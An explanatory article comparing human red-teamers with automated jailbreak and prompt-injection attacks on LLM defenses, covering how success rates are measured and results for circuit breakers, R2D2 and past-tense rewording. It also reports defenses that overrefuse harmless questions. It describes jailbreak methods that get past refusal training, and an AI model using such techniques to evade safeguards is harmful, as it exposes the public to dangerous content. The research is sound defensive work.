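# Why defenses that stop automated attacks still fall to human attackers

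## What are automated attacks, human attackers and defenses, and how is success measured?

A large language model is a program that continues text. A chat assistant such as ChatGPT is one that its developer has trained further to answer people usefully. An assistant that answered everything would also help someone plan a fraud or a poisoning, so developers train their models to refuse some requests and often add other protections. Researchers test these defenses with automated attacks, in which a program writes and improves messages without anyone choosing each one, and with human attackers. The human is usually a *red-teamer*, who attacks with permission to find weaknesses before malicious attackers do. The two tests often give different results, and a defense that stops nearly every automated attack can fail against a skilled person in minutes.

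Whether the fault then lies with the programs or with the defenses is hard to judge without knowing what each test counted.

### How a model comes to refuse, and two ways to attack it

After its initial training on a vast amount of text, a model does not reliably refuse harmful requests. Developers train it to refuse through fine-tuning, a second and much smaller round of training. In one common version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and the training makes the kind they prefer more likely. If they consistently prefer a refusal over an answer that explains how to make a nerve agent, the model becomes likely to refuse similar requests. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, call the result a refusal mechanism, meaning that the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it. Fine-tuning changes which answers are likely but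 is not meant to delete information the model has learned.

A *jailbreak* is an input that a user gives a model to make it produce what its developer trained or set it to refuse. In a *prompt injection*, the user is the victim rather than the attacker. Someone else plants text in an email, web page or file that the model will read, and the text makes the model act against the user. Prompt injection matters most for agents, which are models that can call tools such as a mailbox or a bank account. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to language models receiving both instructions and data as text, with no formal way to tell them apart. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), jailbreaks mostly concern content that could harm the public, while injections harm particular users by leaking their data or deleting their files.

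### What defenders do

Other defenses build on refusal training. One of them, *adversarial training*, adds attacks to the training data so that the model learns to resist them. Some designers collect a fixed list of attacks before training. Mazeika and colleagues instead use an algorithm that keeps revising the attacks against the model as the model trains.

Other defenses act on the model's internal states, the long lists of numbers it computes on the way from input to output. *Circuit breakers*, also called representation rerouting or RR, train the model so that these states break down when it begins to produce harmful output. *Latent adversarial training* pushes the internal states toward bad behavior during training and teaches the model to behave well anyway. Researchers disagree about how to classify these methods. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn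 Human Jailbreaks Yet*, treat both as attack-agnostic, meaning not fitted to any particular attack. Nasr and colleagues classify circuit breakers as training against existing attacks, because the training set includes adversarial examples.

*Machine unlearning* tries to remove hazardous technical facts from the model while leaving its other knowledge intact, so that even a successful jailbreak could not extract them.

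*Added prompts* put text around the input without changing the model. Spotlighting, for example, uses special markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted data to keep the model on that task.

A *classifier safeguard* is a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks those it judges harmful. Developers like these safeguards because they can add one without retraining the model it protects. Nasr and colleagues also tested a smaller group of defenses that rely on a secret, such as a hidden key that the model must repeat correctly before the system trusts the incoming data.

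### One loop for machines and people

Nasr and colleagues describe nearly every attack on a language model as the same four-step loop. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores them by how the target responds, selects the promising ones, and updates whatever produces the next batch. The table shows these steps for four attackers.

| Attacker | Propose | Score | Select | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
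| Gradient method | Calculate which swaps of single tokens (word fragments) should help | How probable the harmful continuation has become | The best swaps | Put them into the input and repeat |
| Reinforcement-learning attacker | A language model writes a candidate | A reward computed from the target's behavior | High-reward candidates | Change the attacking model's own weights |
| Evolutionary search | A language model rewrites earlier candidates | Written feedback and a grade | The best of several different sorts | Refill the pool from which new candidates come |
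| Person | Write or edit a message | Look at what came back | Whatever worked or came close | Rethink the approach |

The reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model without safety training, and it received the methodology section of each defense's paper. In each session it made five attempts at a target and received the reply and a score after each one. The highest of the five scores counted as the session's score. After 32 sessions per target, a training step shifted the attacker's weights toward the attempts that had scored well.

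Automated attacks most easily go wrong in scoring. If the score is only yes or no, a program can't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless try, and its search becomes guessing. For their evolutionary search, Nasr and colleagues therefore had a second language model grade every candidate from 1 to 10. But a program will exploit any difference between the score and the real aim. In one experiment, the aim was to make the target print a certain phrase, and the attacker raised its score by repeating a string many times. This exploits a known behavior of language models and reveals almost nothing about the defense.

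The human attackers in the same study entered a public competition with 40 challenges, more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They typed their attacks into a text box, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran, and learned at the end whether the attack had worked. Shorter successful attacks earned more points, so participants had a reason to keep refining attacks that already worked.

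A *static attack* is a fixed set of inputs that a tester reuses unchanged against every defense. An *adaptive attack* is designed or tuned against the particular defense under test. Humans and machines can each produce either kind. For example, the "Human Jailbreaks" baseline in HarmBench is a static attack that inserts each new harmful request into templates that people once wrote and posted. No person responds to the defense during the test, so a low score on that baseline is poor evidence that the defense can withstand human attackers.

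### What the attacker can see

In the *white-box setting*, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights, internal states and gradients, which measure how the output would shift with small changes in the input. In the *black-box setting with scores*, the attacker can only send inputs and see the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. In the *black-box setting with text only*, the attacker sees only the model's reply.

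Gradient methods need white-box access, at least to some model. An attacker without white-box access to the target can search on an open model and then try the result on the closed one, which researchers call a transfer attack. Several of Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attacks used the probability of the target words as part of the score, so they needed the middle level of access. Human attackers nearly always work from text alone. The red-teamers in Li and colleagues' study had only a chat window and a choice of three randomness settings, whereas an ordinary programmer can often edit the model's earlier replies or supply the opening words of its answer.

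Comparisons between human and automated attackers tend to give the automated attacks more information. Li and colleagues let two of their six automated attacks read the model's internals. Nasr and colleagues gave their evolutionary search the confidence scores of the classifiers it was trying to evade, while the human competitors did not know whether a defense was present. But Li and colleagues' human red-teamers could send the model as many messages as they liked within their half hour, while the automated attacks could send only one.

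### Counting successes

The standard measure is the *attack success rate*, or ASR. In HarmBench's version, an attack method produces $N$ test inputs for some harmful behavior $y$, the model answers the $i$-th of them with $x'_i$, and a judge $c$ returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(x'_i, y)$$

Papers do not all measure attack success the same way. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that published success rates generally give the share of attack *goals* that somebody reached, and that papers differ on how many tries go into reaching one.

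In an invented example, two programs and two people each make ten attempts at each of five harmful requests. Each cell shows the number of successes out of ten.

| | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 | Request 5 | Per attempt | Per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6/50 = 12% | 1/5 = 20% |
| Program B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/50 = 4% | 2/5 = 40% |
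| Both programs | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8/100 = 8% | 3/5 = 60% |
| Person C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3/50 = 6% | 3/5 = 60% |
| Person D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/50 = 4% | 2/5 = 40% |
| Both people | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5/100 = 5% | 5/5 = 100% |

The *per-attempt* rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. The *per-target* rate is the share of requests on which the attacker succeeded at least once. It is called an *ensemble* rate when several programs count as one attacker, and a *pooled-participant* rate when several people do. Program A has the highest per-attempt rate of the four attackers but the lowest per-target rate. In the same data, the people have a lower per-attempt rate than the programs (5% against 8%) but a higher per-target rate (100% against 60%).

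The studies most relevant to the human advantage use both kinds of grouping. Li and colleagues report an ensemble rate over their six automated attacks and call it an upper bound, which is true for those six. Nasr and colleagues report the share of submissions that succeeded and also a pooled rate, which counts a scenario as broken if any participant breaks it. They warn that the pooled rate compares a crowd, usually somewhat under 500 people per scenario, with a single run of a search program without restarts.

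Extra tries raise a per-target rate even when the attack itself gets no better. If each independent try works with probability $p$, then at least one of $K$ tries works with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p$ at 1%, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, calculate about 60% for 90 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and its rival 31%, where the winner had taken 392 samples per request and the loser one. They also put 160 requests, with no jailbreak at all, to a small version of Llama 2, an open model from 2023. Sampling 50 answers to each at a very high randomness setting gave a per-target rate of 83%. (Some of those requests were fairly harmless to begin with, as they show elsewhere in the paper.)

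### Two benchmarks and their judges

HarmBench, the usual test for jailbreaks, is a list of 510 behaviors that most people would not want a public model to exhibit. Of these, 200 are plain one-line requests, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with a passage of context, and 110 come with an image. A contextual item might pair the profile of an invented voter with a request for an email that persuades her of a falsehood about an election. One of the researchers searched Google for the answers to 20 contextual items and found none, compared with half for an older list called AdvBench. An attack method turns each behavior into test inputs, the target model answers with up to 512 tokens, and a fine-tuned language model classifies whether the answer exhibits the behavior. This classifier agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time. It counts any clear attempt at the behavior as a success, even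 code that would not run, because the benchmark is meant to measure willingness separately from skill. For copyright items, a program instead checks whether the protected text appears.

AgentDojo tests agents against prompt injection in four simulated settings (an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, travel booking and online banking) filled with dummy data. Each test pairs a *user task*, such as paying a bill, with an *injection task*, such as sending money to the attacker. The attacker's text appears where the agent will read it while doing the user task. The 2024 version had 97 user tasks and 629 pairs. It has since grown, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 pairs. Researchers still rely on AgentDojo, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used it to test 13 models.

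AgentDojo measures an attack's success with ordinary code that inspects the simulated world afterward and checks, for example, whether money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this over a language model judge because an injection strong enough to hijack the agent might also hijack the judge. But the automatic check sometimes failed in Nasr and colleagues' competition, and human judges had to settle appeals.

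Jailbreaks have no concrete outcome to check, such as a changed bank balance, so a judge has to decide whether each one succeeded, and the choice of judge can affect the result more than anything else. Nguyen and colleagues tested three small open models with an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A judge that checked only for stock refusal phrases counted 96.0% of the 150 cases as successes. A language model that also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing counted 2.7%. On one of the three models, 31 of the 50 final answers only translated the request back into English.

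Chouldechova and colleagues give the general relation. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the judge catches a share TPR of real successes, and it wrongly passes a share FPR of failures, then on average

$$\text{reported ASR} = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose an attack succeeds half the time against each of two models, and a judge labels 80% of the answers from each model correctly. On the first model, the judge catches 90% of the successful attacks but also counts 30% of the failed ones as successes, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the second, those shares are 76% and 16%, so the measured rate is 46% and the second model looks safer, even though the attack succeeds equally often against both.

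The same bias can favor one kind of attacker. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that attacks built from strings of nonsense characters make models ramble, and that judges mistake some of the rambling for compliance. Such strings come mostly from automated attacks, so this error would inflate automated success rates and make the human lead look smaller than it is. In Li and colleagues' study, a human jailbreak had to pass review by the red-teamer who made it, a second person and finally a classifier built on GPT-4o. Automated successes went through the same classifier and then human review. These checks make lenient grading an unlikely explanation for the human lead they found.

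## How large is the gap between human and automated attackers?

How far human attackers lead depends heavily on which automated attack they are compared with. In 2024, experienced red-teamers testing two defenses that had looked strong broke more than six times as many test cases as six standard attack programs combined. In 2025, a crowd of people clearly beat a search program that adapted to its target, but the best individual only just beat it. In 2026, OpenAI reported that a trained attacker did better than the human attacks from a public competition.

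### Red-teamers against six standard attacks

In August 2024, Li and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published the study that made the gap visible. They tested four defenses on 240 HarmBench behaviors, leaving out the copyright items. All four defenses were applied to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a small open model of that year. The first two were circuit breakers (RR) and latent adversarial training (LAT). The third, DERTA, trains a model to refuse even when it is already partway into a harmful answer. The fourth, CYGNET, is a closed product of the security company Gray Swan AI that also uses circuit breaking.

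Most of the red-teamers had already tested at least three leading language models before those models were released. One person had up to 30 minutes for each behavior. If that attempt succeeded only in part, a second person started over without seeing the first person's work, and a third tried if a reviewer rejected the result. A behavior could therefore take up to three people and 90 minutes.

Li and colleagues ran six published automated attacks at HarmBench's default settings. GCG and AutoPrompt use gradients to choose token swaps, while the other four need only the model's outputs. In PAIR, for example, a second language model keeps rewriting a request based on the target's replies.

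| Defense | Best single program | Six programs together | People | People's lead over the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4% (PAIR) | 8.3% | 51.7% | 43.4 points |
| LAT | 5.8% (PAIR) | 10.0% | 75.4% | 65.4 points |
| DERTA | 35.0% (GCG) | 68.3% | 87.9% | 19.6 points |
| CYGNET | 0% (from the defense's own paper) | 0% (from the defense's own paper) | 70.4% | not comparable |

All the rates are shares of the 240 behaviors, so sampling error is at most about six percentage points either way, and chance can't explain leads of 43 and 65 points. People broke RR on 124 behaviors, while automated attacks broke it on 20.

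The lead is much smaller for DERTA, partly because the programs together broke 68.3% of the behaviors, which limited people's possible lead to 31.7 points. No single program broke more than 35.0%, which means that different programs broke largely different behaviors. Anyone who had tested DERTA with just one program would have badly overrated it.

The automated scores were also a poor guide to which defense would hold up best against people. RR and LAT differed by only four behaviors under the ensemble, but people broke LAT on 57 more behaviors than RR. CYGNET did better than RR against programs but worse against people. Li and colleagues also found differences by subject. Harassment and bullying, for instance, were harder for the programs than for the red-teamers.

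Successful attacks took 12.6 minutes on average against DERTA, 13.9 against RR, 16.5 against CYGNET and 17.3 against LAT. These averages exclude failed attacks, so they don't measure how hard a defense is to break. RR was the hardest of the four to break, yet successful attacks on it were faster than those on LAT or CYGNET. If anything, the half-hour limit probably lowers the human success rates, since a real criminal wants an answer to one or two requests rather than 240 and can spend all week on them.

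The CYGNET row needs more care than the others. Li and colleagues ran no automated attacks on CYGNET. They copied the zeros from the paper that introduced the defense, which used the same HarmBench behaviors but perhaps a different system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message). On Gray Swan's chat website, a conversation ended as soon as the circuit breaker fired, but the red-teamers used a programming interface that let them continue. For the 70.4% human success rate, Li and colleagues counted only the 169 behaviors the red-teamers broke before the breaker fired. Including the 17 they broke afterward would raise the rate to 77.5%.

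Li and colleagues also tested machine unlearning by applying a method called RMU to the same Llama model and asking it 43 open-ended questions about hazardous biology. People recovered about 17 more answers than the best single program and about 11 more than all six programs together, a lead of 25.6 percentage points, so the programs clearly missed knowledge that was still in the model. But the red-teamers had no technical training in biosecurity and found the half-hour limit too short. Li and colleagues therefore removed it, let people pick their questions, and stopped after 240 hours in total, or more than five hours per question. Successful submissions took 20.5 minutes on average, so most of the time must have gone into failed attempts. Even with these changes, people succeeded less often than against any of the four HarmBench defenses.

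### A crowd against an adaptive search

Six automated attacks at default settings are a weak baseline for comparison with human attackers. In 2025 Nasr and colleagues reported a 100% attack success rate on HarmBench against circuit breakers, using a reinforcement-learning attack adapted to the defense. Comparing people with an adaptive program is therefore a better test of whether people can do something that programs can't.

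Nasr and colleagues made that comparison with their public competition, which covered ten models and five defenses on AgentDojo tasks. They also ran their evolutionary search, with up to 800 queries to the target, in 29 scenarios, each pairing a defense with a particular model. The search broke 69% of these scenarios, while the human participants collectively broke all of them. A static attack broke none of the competition's scenarios.

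The 31-point lead over the search comes from combining all the human attackers' results, and it mostly disappears for individuals. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, compared with 69% for the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The best competitor's lead amounts to about two scenarios, which is too small to show which attacker is better. Three self-selected competitors are also a tiny sample, and they put more effort into some scenarios than into others.

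The search probably had room to improve. It usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 queries, and its results varied a lot from run to run, so Nasr and colleagues think several independent runs would help it considerably. If a second run broke half of the nine scenarios that the first one missed, the search would overtake the best individual. A crowd already has the benefit of separate runs, because each participant starts from a different place. People needed fewer queries (as few as 50 for the best participant), but a person takes far longer than a program to write each one.

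### How a crowd wins when most of its attacks fail

Although the pooled success rate was 100%, the success rate per submission was often low. Only 0.2 to 0.3% of submissions worked against GPT-5 Mini protected by prompt sandwiching, depending on how much reasoning the model did, while 43.7% worked against Gemini 2.5 Flash protected by spotlighting.

Both figures are compatible with a pooled rate of 100%, because one success by anybody is enough. If 400 people each submit five attacks on a scenario and only one of the 2,000 works, the per-submission rate is 0.05% and the pooled rate is 100%. Failed attempts by beginners lower the per-submission rate but not the pooled one. Nasr and colleagues warn that most submissions may come from beginners and from people who resubmit in bulk, possibly by script. The reward for short attacks probably added failures, because people whose attacks worked kept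 shortening them until they stopped working.

Who took part and how hard they tried can even outweigh the effect of a defense. Submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 23.8% of the time with the PromptGuard detector and 9.3% without it. Attacks succeeded more often with the detector on five of the six models in that test. A filter that only blocks inputs can hardly make an agent easier to hijack. More likely, different people attacked the two versions, or the same people had more practice when they attacked one of them. Per-submission success rates from an open competition are therefore a bad way to compare defenses.

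Some of these rates seem inconsistent with Nasr and colleagues' statement that competitors beat every challenge. Their appendix lists a rate of 0.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with extended thinking off, when protected by MELON, a defense that runs the agent a second time without the user's request and looks for suspicious tool calls. It also lists 0.0% for GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, both with and without a detector from the company Protect AI.

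Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.0% under MELON could be the result of rounding only if fewer than 1 in 2,000 submissions worked. The paper reports 69 successful human attacks on MELON, and the rates for the six models under MELON add up to 6.3%. If each model drew the same number of submissions, each drew about 1,100, and a single success would have appeared as 0.1%. For a success to round down to 0.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have to have drawn nearly twice that many. That's possible, since people may keep attacking a model that resists them, but a true zero seems more likely.

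A difference in the success rule is a more likely explanation. The competition's automatic check required the agent to complete both the attacker's task and the user's. For the main results, as for the search, Nasr and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent completed the attacker's task, whether or not it also completed the user's. An injection that achieved only the attacker's task would therefore count in the main text but not under the stricter rule. If the appendix rates follow the stricter rule, the actual number of submissions was also lower than 1,100, which makes rounding even less plausible.

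The meaning of "challenge" may also explain part of the discrepancy. The appendix describes two challenges for each defense, one with the defense and one without, and then breaks the results down by model. If breaking any one model counted as beating the challenge, some models could have gone unbroken. That would make the statement about challenges consistent with the zero rows, but not the 100% figure for the 29 scenarios, unless the zero rows are for other scenarios. The appendix gives percentages without counts, so the question remains open. Either way, GPT-5 withstood nearly everything the crowd tried on that task.

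### What the comparisons leave unequal

Neither study gave people and programs equal conditions. Some of the programs had better access to the target, but most of the human successes in Li and colleagues' study took more than one message, and the automated attacks had only one. People also had up to three half-hour tries, while the programs had a fixed number of steps. Judging was stricter for people, because a final GPT-4o check rejected between 6% and 12% of the jailbreaks that human reviewers had accepted. Nasr and colleagues compared a whole crowd of people with one run of the automated search. Some of these differences help people and some help programs, and neither study measures the balance. The studies therefore can't show that people are better attackers per hour or per dollar, and Li and colleagues warn against a one-to-one reading (they put the cost of human red-teaming at orders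 of magnitude above that of automated attacks). But a successful attack still exposes a weakness in a defense, even when the comparison is unequal. People with a chat window got harmful answers on 124 of 240 behaviors from a model that the six programs together had broken on 20, so the automated score badly understated how breakable that model was, whatever the cause of the gap.

### Newer results on agents

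The newer comparisons concern prompt injection. Their main source of human attacks is the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public competition that Gray Swan AI runs with AI developers and the British and American government institutes for AI security. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports on the first edition, held in late 2025, in which 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios for $40,000 in prizes. In most scenarios, an injection had to make the agent do something harmful without mentioning it in its final reply. Attackers could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, but they could insert only one piece of text and had to succeed within one agent turn.

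Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all models, 8,648 of 271,588 attempts succeeded, or 3.2%. But participants could see the agent's response before asking for a verdict, and they asked for only 67,634 verdicts. Measured against those submissions, the success rate was 12.8%.

Successful attacks on each model accumulated at a roughly constant rate, so people didn't seem to be running out of attacks when the competition closed. But for some pairs of model and scenario, nobody found an attack that worked, whereas the large crowd in Nasr and colleagues' study succeeded in all 29 scenarios.

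Dziemian and colleagues tested only human attackers. Gray Swan also sells an automated attacker called Shade, and some developers now use both kinds. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes tests of Reflection's model Beam with Shade and with the Arena. The Arena ran again several times up to August 2026.

The most direct contest between people and a program came from OpenAI in July 2026. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that OpenAI trained specifically to attack other models. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and used reinforcement learning, rewarding the attacker when an injection worked and rewarding a varied group of defending models when they resisted it and finished their own task. The training used about as much computing power as the same stage of training for a production GPT-5 model, and almost certainly cost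 many times the Arena's prize money.

Wallace and colleagues then took the Arena's 2025 scenarios, removed the human-written attacks, and had models write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5, writing a single attack with no chance to test it first, did about as well on average as the human red-teamers had. It did better when it could try out drafts on the defender. GPT-Red did best, beating the human red-teamers by a wide margin.

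This is good evidence that a program can now beat the average human competitor at a well-defined attack task, but weaker evidence about the best people. Wallace and colleagues compared average success rates, whereas the 100% in Nasr and colleagues' competition credited people with the best result among hundreds. The human average was also not a very high bar, since GPT-5.5 could match it blind. OpenAI was testing its own attacker on its own model, after training that attacker against other models in the same family. People had also done part of the work already by designing the scenarios and deciding where the injection would go and what it should achieve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red isn't better than people in every respect, since people may come up with scenarios or kinds of attack that it wouldn't try.

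OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. In the Arena scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded against the new model in less than 4% of attempts. None of the human attacks from the 2025 competition worked, and the one apparent success was a grading error. But these were static attacks that people wrote against older models, so the result doesn't show how the same people would do against GPT-5.6 with a few weeks and a prize to win.

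*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, September 2026) tested one defense against both human experts and adaptive automated attacks. The defense converts all untrusted text into an image before the model reads it, because models are less likely to follow instructions in an image than in text. Seven experts spent 144 hours attacking four models on AgentDojo's banking tasks, at a cost of about $20,000. Zhang and colleagues also ran two automated attacks. One used reinforcement learning to find short endings for an injection, and the other used an agent to rewrite whole injections based on the target's responses. They then replayed all the discovered attacks against six models and counted a test case as broken if any attack worked.

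| Model | Fixed templates, no defense | All attackers pooled, no defense | Fixed templates, with defense | All attackers pooled, with defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 14.3% | 0.0% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% | 97.6% | 0.8% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2% | 83.3% | 7.7% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 50.8% | 77.8% | 12.3% | 40.0% |
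| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 90.0% | 100.0% | 49.2% | 97.8% |

The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the fixed templates ran on all four AgentDojo settings and the pooled attacks only on banking, but that alone is hard to accept as an explanation for the differences. Without any defense, Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted nearly all the fixed templates, but the pooled attacks succeeded in almost every case. With the defense, GPT-5.5 resisted every template, but the pooled attacks still succeeded in one case out of six. The pooled rates combine the experts' attacks with the programs', so they don't measure how much of the gap is due to people alone.

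## Do trained defenses learn to resist harm, or to recognize the attacks they were trained on?

Human attackers may succeed more often than automated attacks because safety training teaches a model to recognize the attacks it was trained on, and people write different ones. Or the model may have learned to refuse harmful requests in general, but not reliably enough. Experiments can partly separate these explanations, because a model that has learned only what its training attacks look like should do much worse when attacks look different.

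### Average loss and the worst input

Training adjusts a model's parameters $\theta$ to lower a loss $\ell(\theta,a)$, which is high when the model complies with an attack $a$ and low when it refuses. The developer has some mix of attacks $P$ and minimizes the average loss over it:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim P}\big[\ell(\theta,a)\big]$$

Attackers have no reason to draw from $P$. They use whatever works, out of the set $\mathcal{A}$ of all the inputs they could find and send. A developer who wants security therefore has to solve a different problem:

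$$\min_\theta\ \max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\ \ell(\theta,a)$$

A defense's overall attack success rate (ASR) can be far lower than its ASR against one family of attacks. In an invented example, a test set contains 9,500 attacks from family A and 500 from family B. The defense lets through 1% of family A and 60% of family B, so 95 + 300 = 395 of the 10,000 attacks succeed, an ASR of just under 4% per attempt. But an attacker who sends only family B succeeds 60% of the time, and one who doesn't know which family is stronger can try one of each. If the tester had used 50 attacks from B and 9,950 from A, the same defense would have had an overall ASR of about 1.3%.

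Adversarial training falls between the two objectives. *MixAT* (2025), a paper on training against several kinds of attack at once, gives the usual form:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in N(x)}\ell(\theta,x')\Big]$$

For each harmful request $x$ in a dataset $D$, the training program searches a neighborhood $N(x)$ for the worst variant $x'$ and lowers the loss on it. The neighborhood may contain the request followed by any string of tokens, paraphrases of the request, or versions with small changes to the numbers that represent its words inside the model. The formula now includes a maximum, but only over $N(x)$, and it still averages over $D$. An attacker can use a variant outside $N(x)$ or start from a request unlike anything in $D$. Whether the defense holds against these attacks depends on how well the training generalizes, which can only be determined by testing.

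### What R2D2 learned from GCG

Mazeika and colleagues made such a measurement in 2024, when they released a defense called R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) together with HarmBench. They trained it against GCG, which appends a string of mostly meaningless tokens to a request. One GCG attack on a model of this size took about 20 minutes, too long to repeat from scratch at every training step, so they kept a pool of 180 attacks. At each of 500 steps, they took eight attacks from the pool and improved them with five more rounds of GCG against the current model. They then trained the model to give the harmful target text a lower probability and a fixed refusal a higher one, and added ordinary chat data to keep the model useful. The attacks changed as the model did, but all of them were generated with GCG.

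The natural comparison is Zephyr 7B, an open chat model with the same base model and no safety training. The table shows the share of test inputs that succeeded, first for HarmBench's plain requests, then for its contextual ones.

| Attack | Zephyr, plain | R2D2, plain | Zephyr, with context | R2D2, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the bare request) | 83.0% | 1.0% | 86.0% | 48.0% |
| GCG | 90.5% | 0.0% | 90.0% | 21.0% |
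| GCG strings found on other models | 78.6% | 0.0% | 82.3% | 0.0% |
| Fixed human templates | 83.4% | 5.2% | 88.7% | 36.2% |
| PAIR | 70.0% | 57.5% | 85.0% | 67.0% |
| TAP | 83.0% | 76.5% | 91.0% | 78.0% |

On plain requests, R2D2 cut GCG's success rate from 90.5% to zero, but cut TAP's by only 6.5 points. TAP is similar to PAIR but explores several lines of rewriting at once, and both produce prompts in ordinary English.

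R2D2 learned more than how to stop GCG. It refused nearly all the bare requests and held up well against the old human-written templates, which contain no gibberish. But the templates, like GCG, keep the wording of the harmful request and add text around it. PAIR and TAP rewrite the request itself, and most of R2D2's protection disappeared against them. R2D2 may have learned to refuse certain phrasings of harmful requests, with or without added text.

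R2D2 complied with 48.0% of the requests with context when they were sent without any disguise. When the same requests carried GCG strings found on other models, it complied with none. Even GCG strings tuned on R2D2 itself reached only 21.0%, so an attacker who used GCG did worse than one who simply asked. These meaningless strings don't lower compliance in every model, since Zephyr complied with the requests almost as often with the strings as without them. R2D2 had most likely learned to refuse requests because they contained such a string. A tester who ran only GCG would have concluded that R2D2 was much safer on these requests than it was.

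A later test found the opposite mistake as well. *MixAT* reports how R2D2 handled 40 harmless questions phrased like the ones in HarmBench. R2D2 answered 30% of them, while undefended Zephyr answered all of them. Yet it complied with 65% of 40 harmful requests when an attack program had rewritten them as persuasive appeals. So R2D2 often refused harmless questions that sounded like the benchmark and often answered harmful ones that didn't. (The same test found much lower rates for PAIR and TAP than Mazeika and colleagues did, 7.5% and 15%, on a smaller set of requests. The two papers disagree about which rewriting attack works on R2D2, but each found one that does.)

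### Requests in the past tense

Even simple rewriting can work. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo rephrase 100 harmful requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench as questions about the past. They tried each request up to 20 times and counted it as a success if any attempt worked.

GPT-4o complied with 1% of the direct requests and 88% of the past-tense ones, as judged by GPT-4. Repeated attempts explain only part of the increase, since the rate was already 57% on the first attempt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 0% to 53%, Llama 3 8B from 0% to 27%, and R2D2 from 23% to 98%. Success rates were lower with a stricter judge (65% for GPT-4o and 56% for R2D2), so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it appeared with every judge.

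A developer can fix a known attack and leave the general weakness in place, as two OpenAI models show. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested both models with GCG strings that had worked on an open model. By the stricter judge's count, the strings succeeded on 47% of requests against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% against the newer GPT-4o. The past-tense attack succeeded on 47% against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% against GPT-4o.

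They then tried adding the missing examples to the training data. They wrote 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests and paired each version with a refusal. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples mixed with ordinary conversations, and tested it on the other 50 requests.

| Share of refusals in the fine-tuning data | Past-tense ASR (any of 20 attempts) | Harmless borderline requests refused |
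|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Once the model had training examples in the past tense, it readily extended refusal to 50 new requests. Examples in the present tense had not taught it to refuse requests in the past tense. This is very direct evidence of overfitting to form, though Andriushchenko and Flammarion didn't test whether the extra data helped against any other kind of rewording. The table also shows why a developer can't simply add examples of every known form, since the 5% mixture stopped the attack completely but multiplied the wrong refusals by seven.

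Overfitting may not account for all of it. Future-tense requests worked less well than past-tense ones on every model, and only 5% worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the training data may contain more harmful requests in the future tense or as hypotheticals, or that models treat historical questions as more benign. If the second explanation is right, the models were partly misjudging intent, because such questions really are more often innocent. The input filters on OpenAI's o1 models had a similar weakness, blocking 78% of the present-tense requests but 27% of the past-tense ones.

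All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are out of date. But the attack is a one-line instruction to an inexpensive language model, and any program can run it. When an attack this simple defeats a defense, the failure is mostly due to the defense and the choice of tests, and only slightly to the power of the search algorithm.

### Filters for improbable text

Some defenses make no attempt to judge harm. A *perplexity filter* runs a language model over the incoming text and measures how improbable that model finds it. For a text of $n$ tokens, the perplexity is

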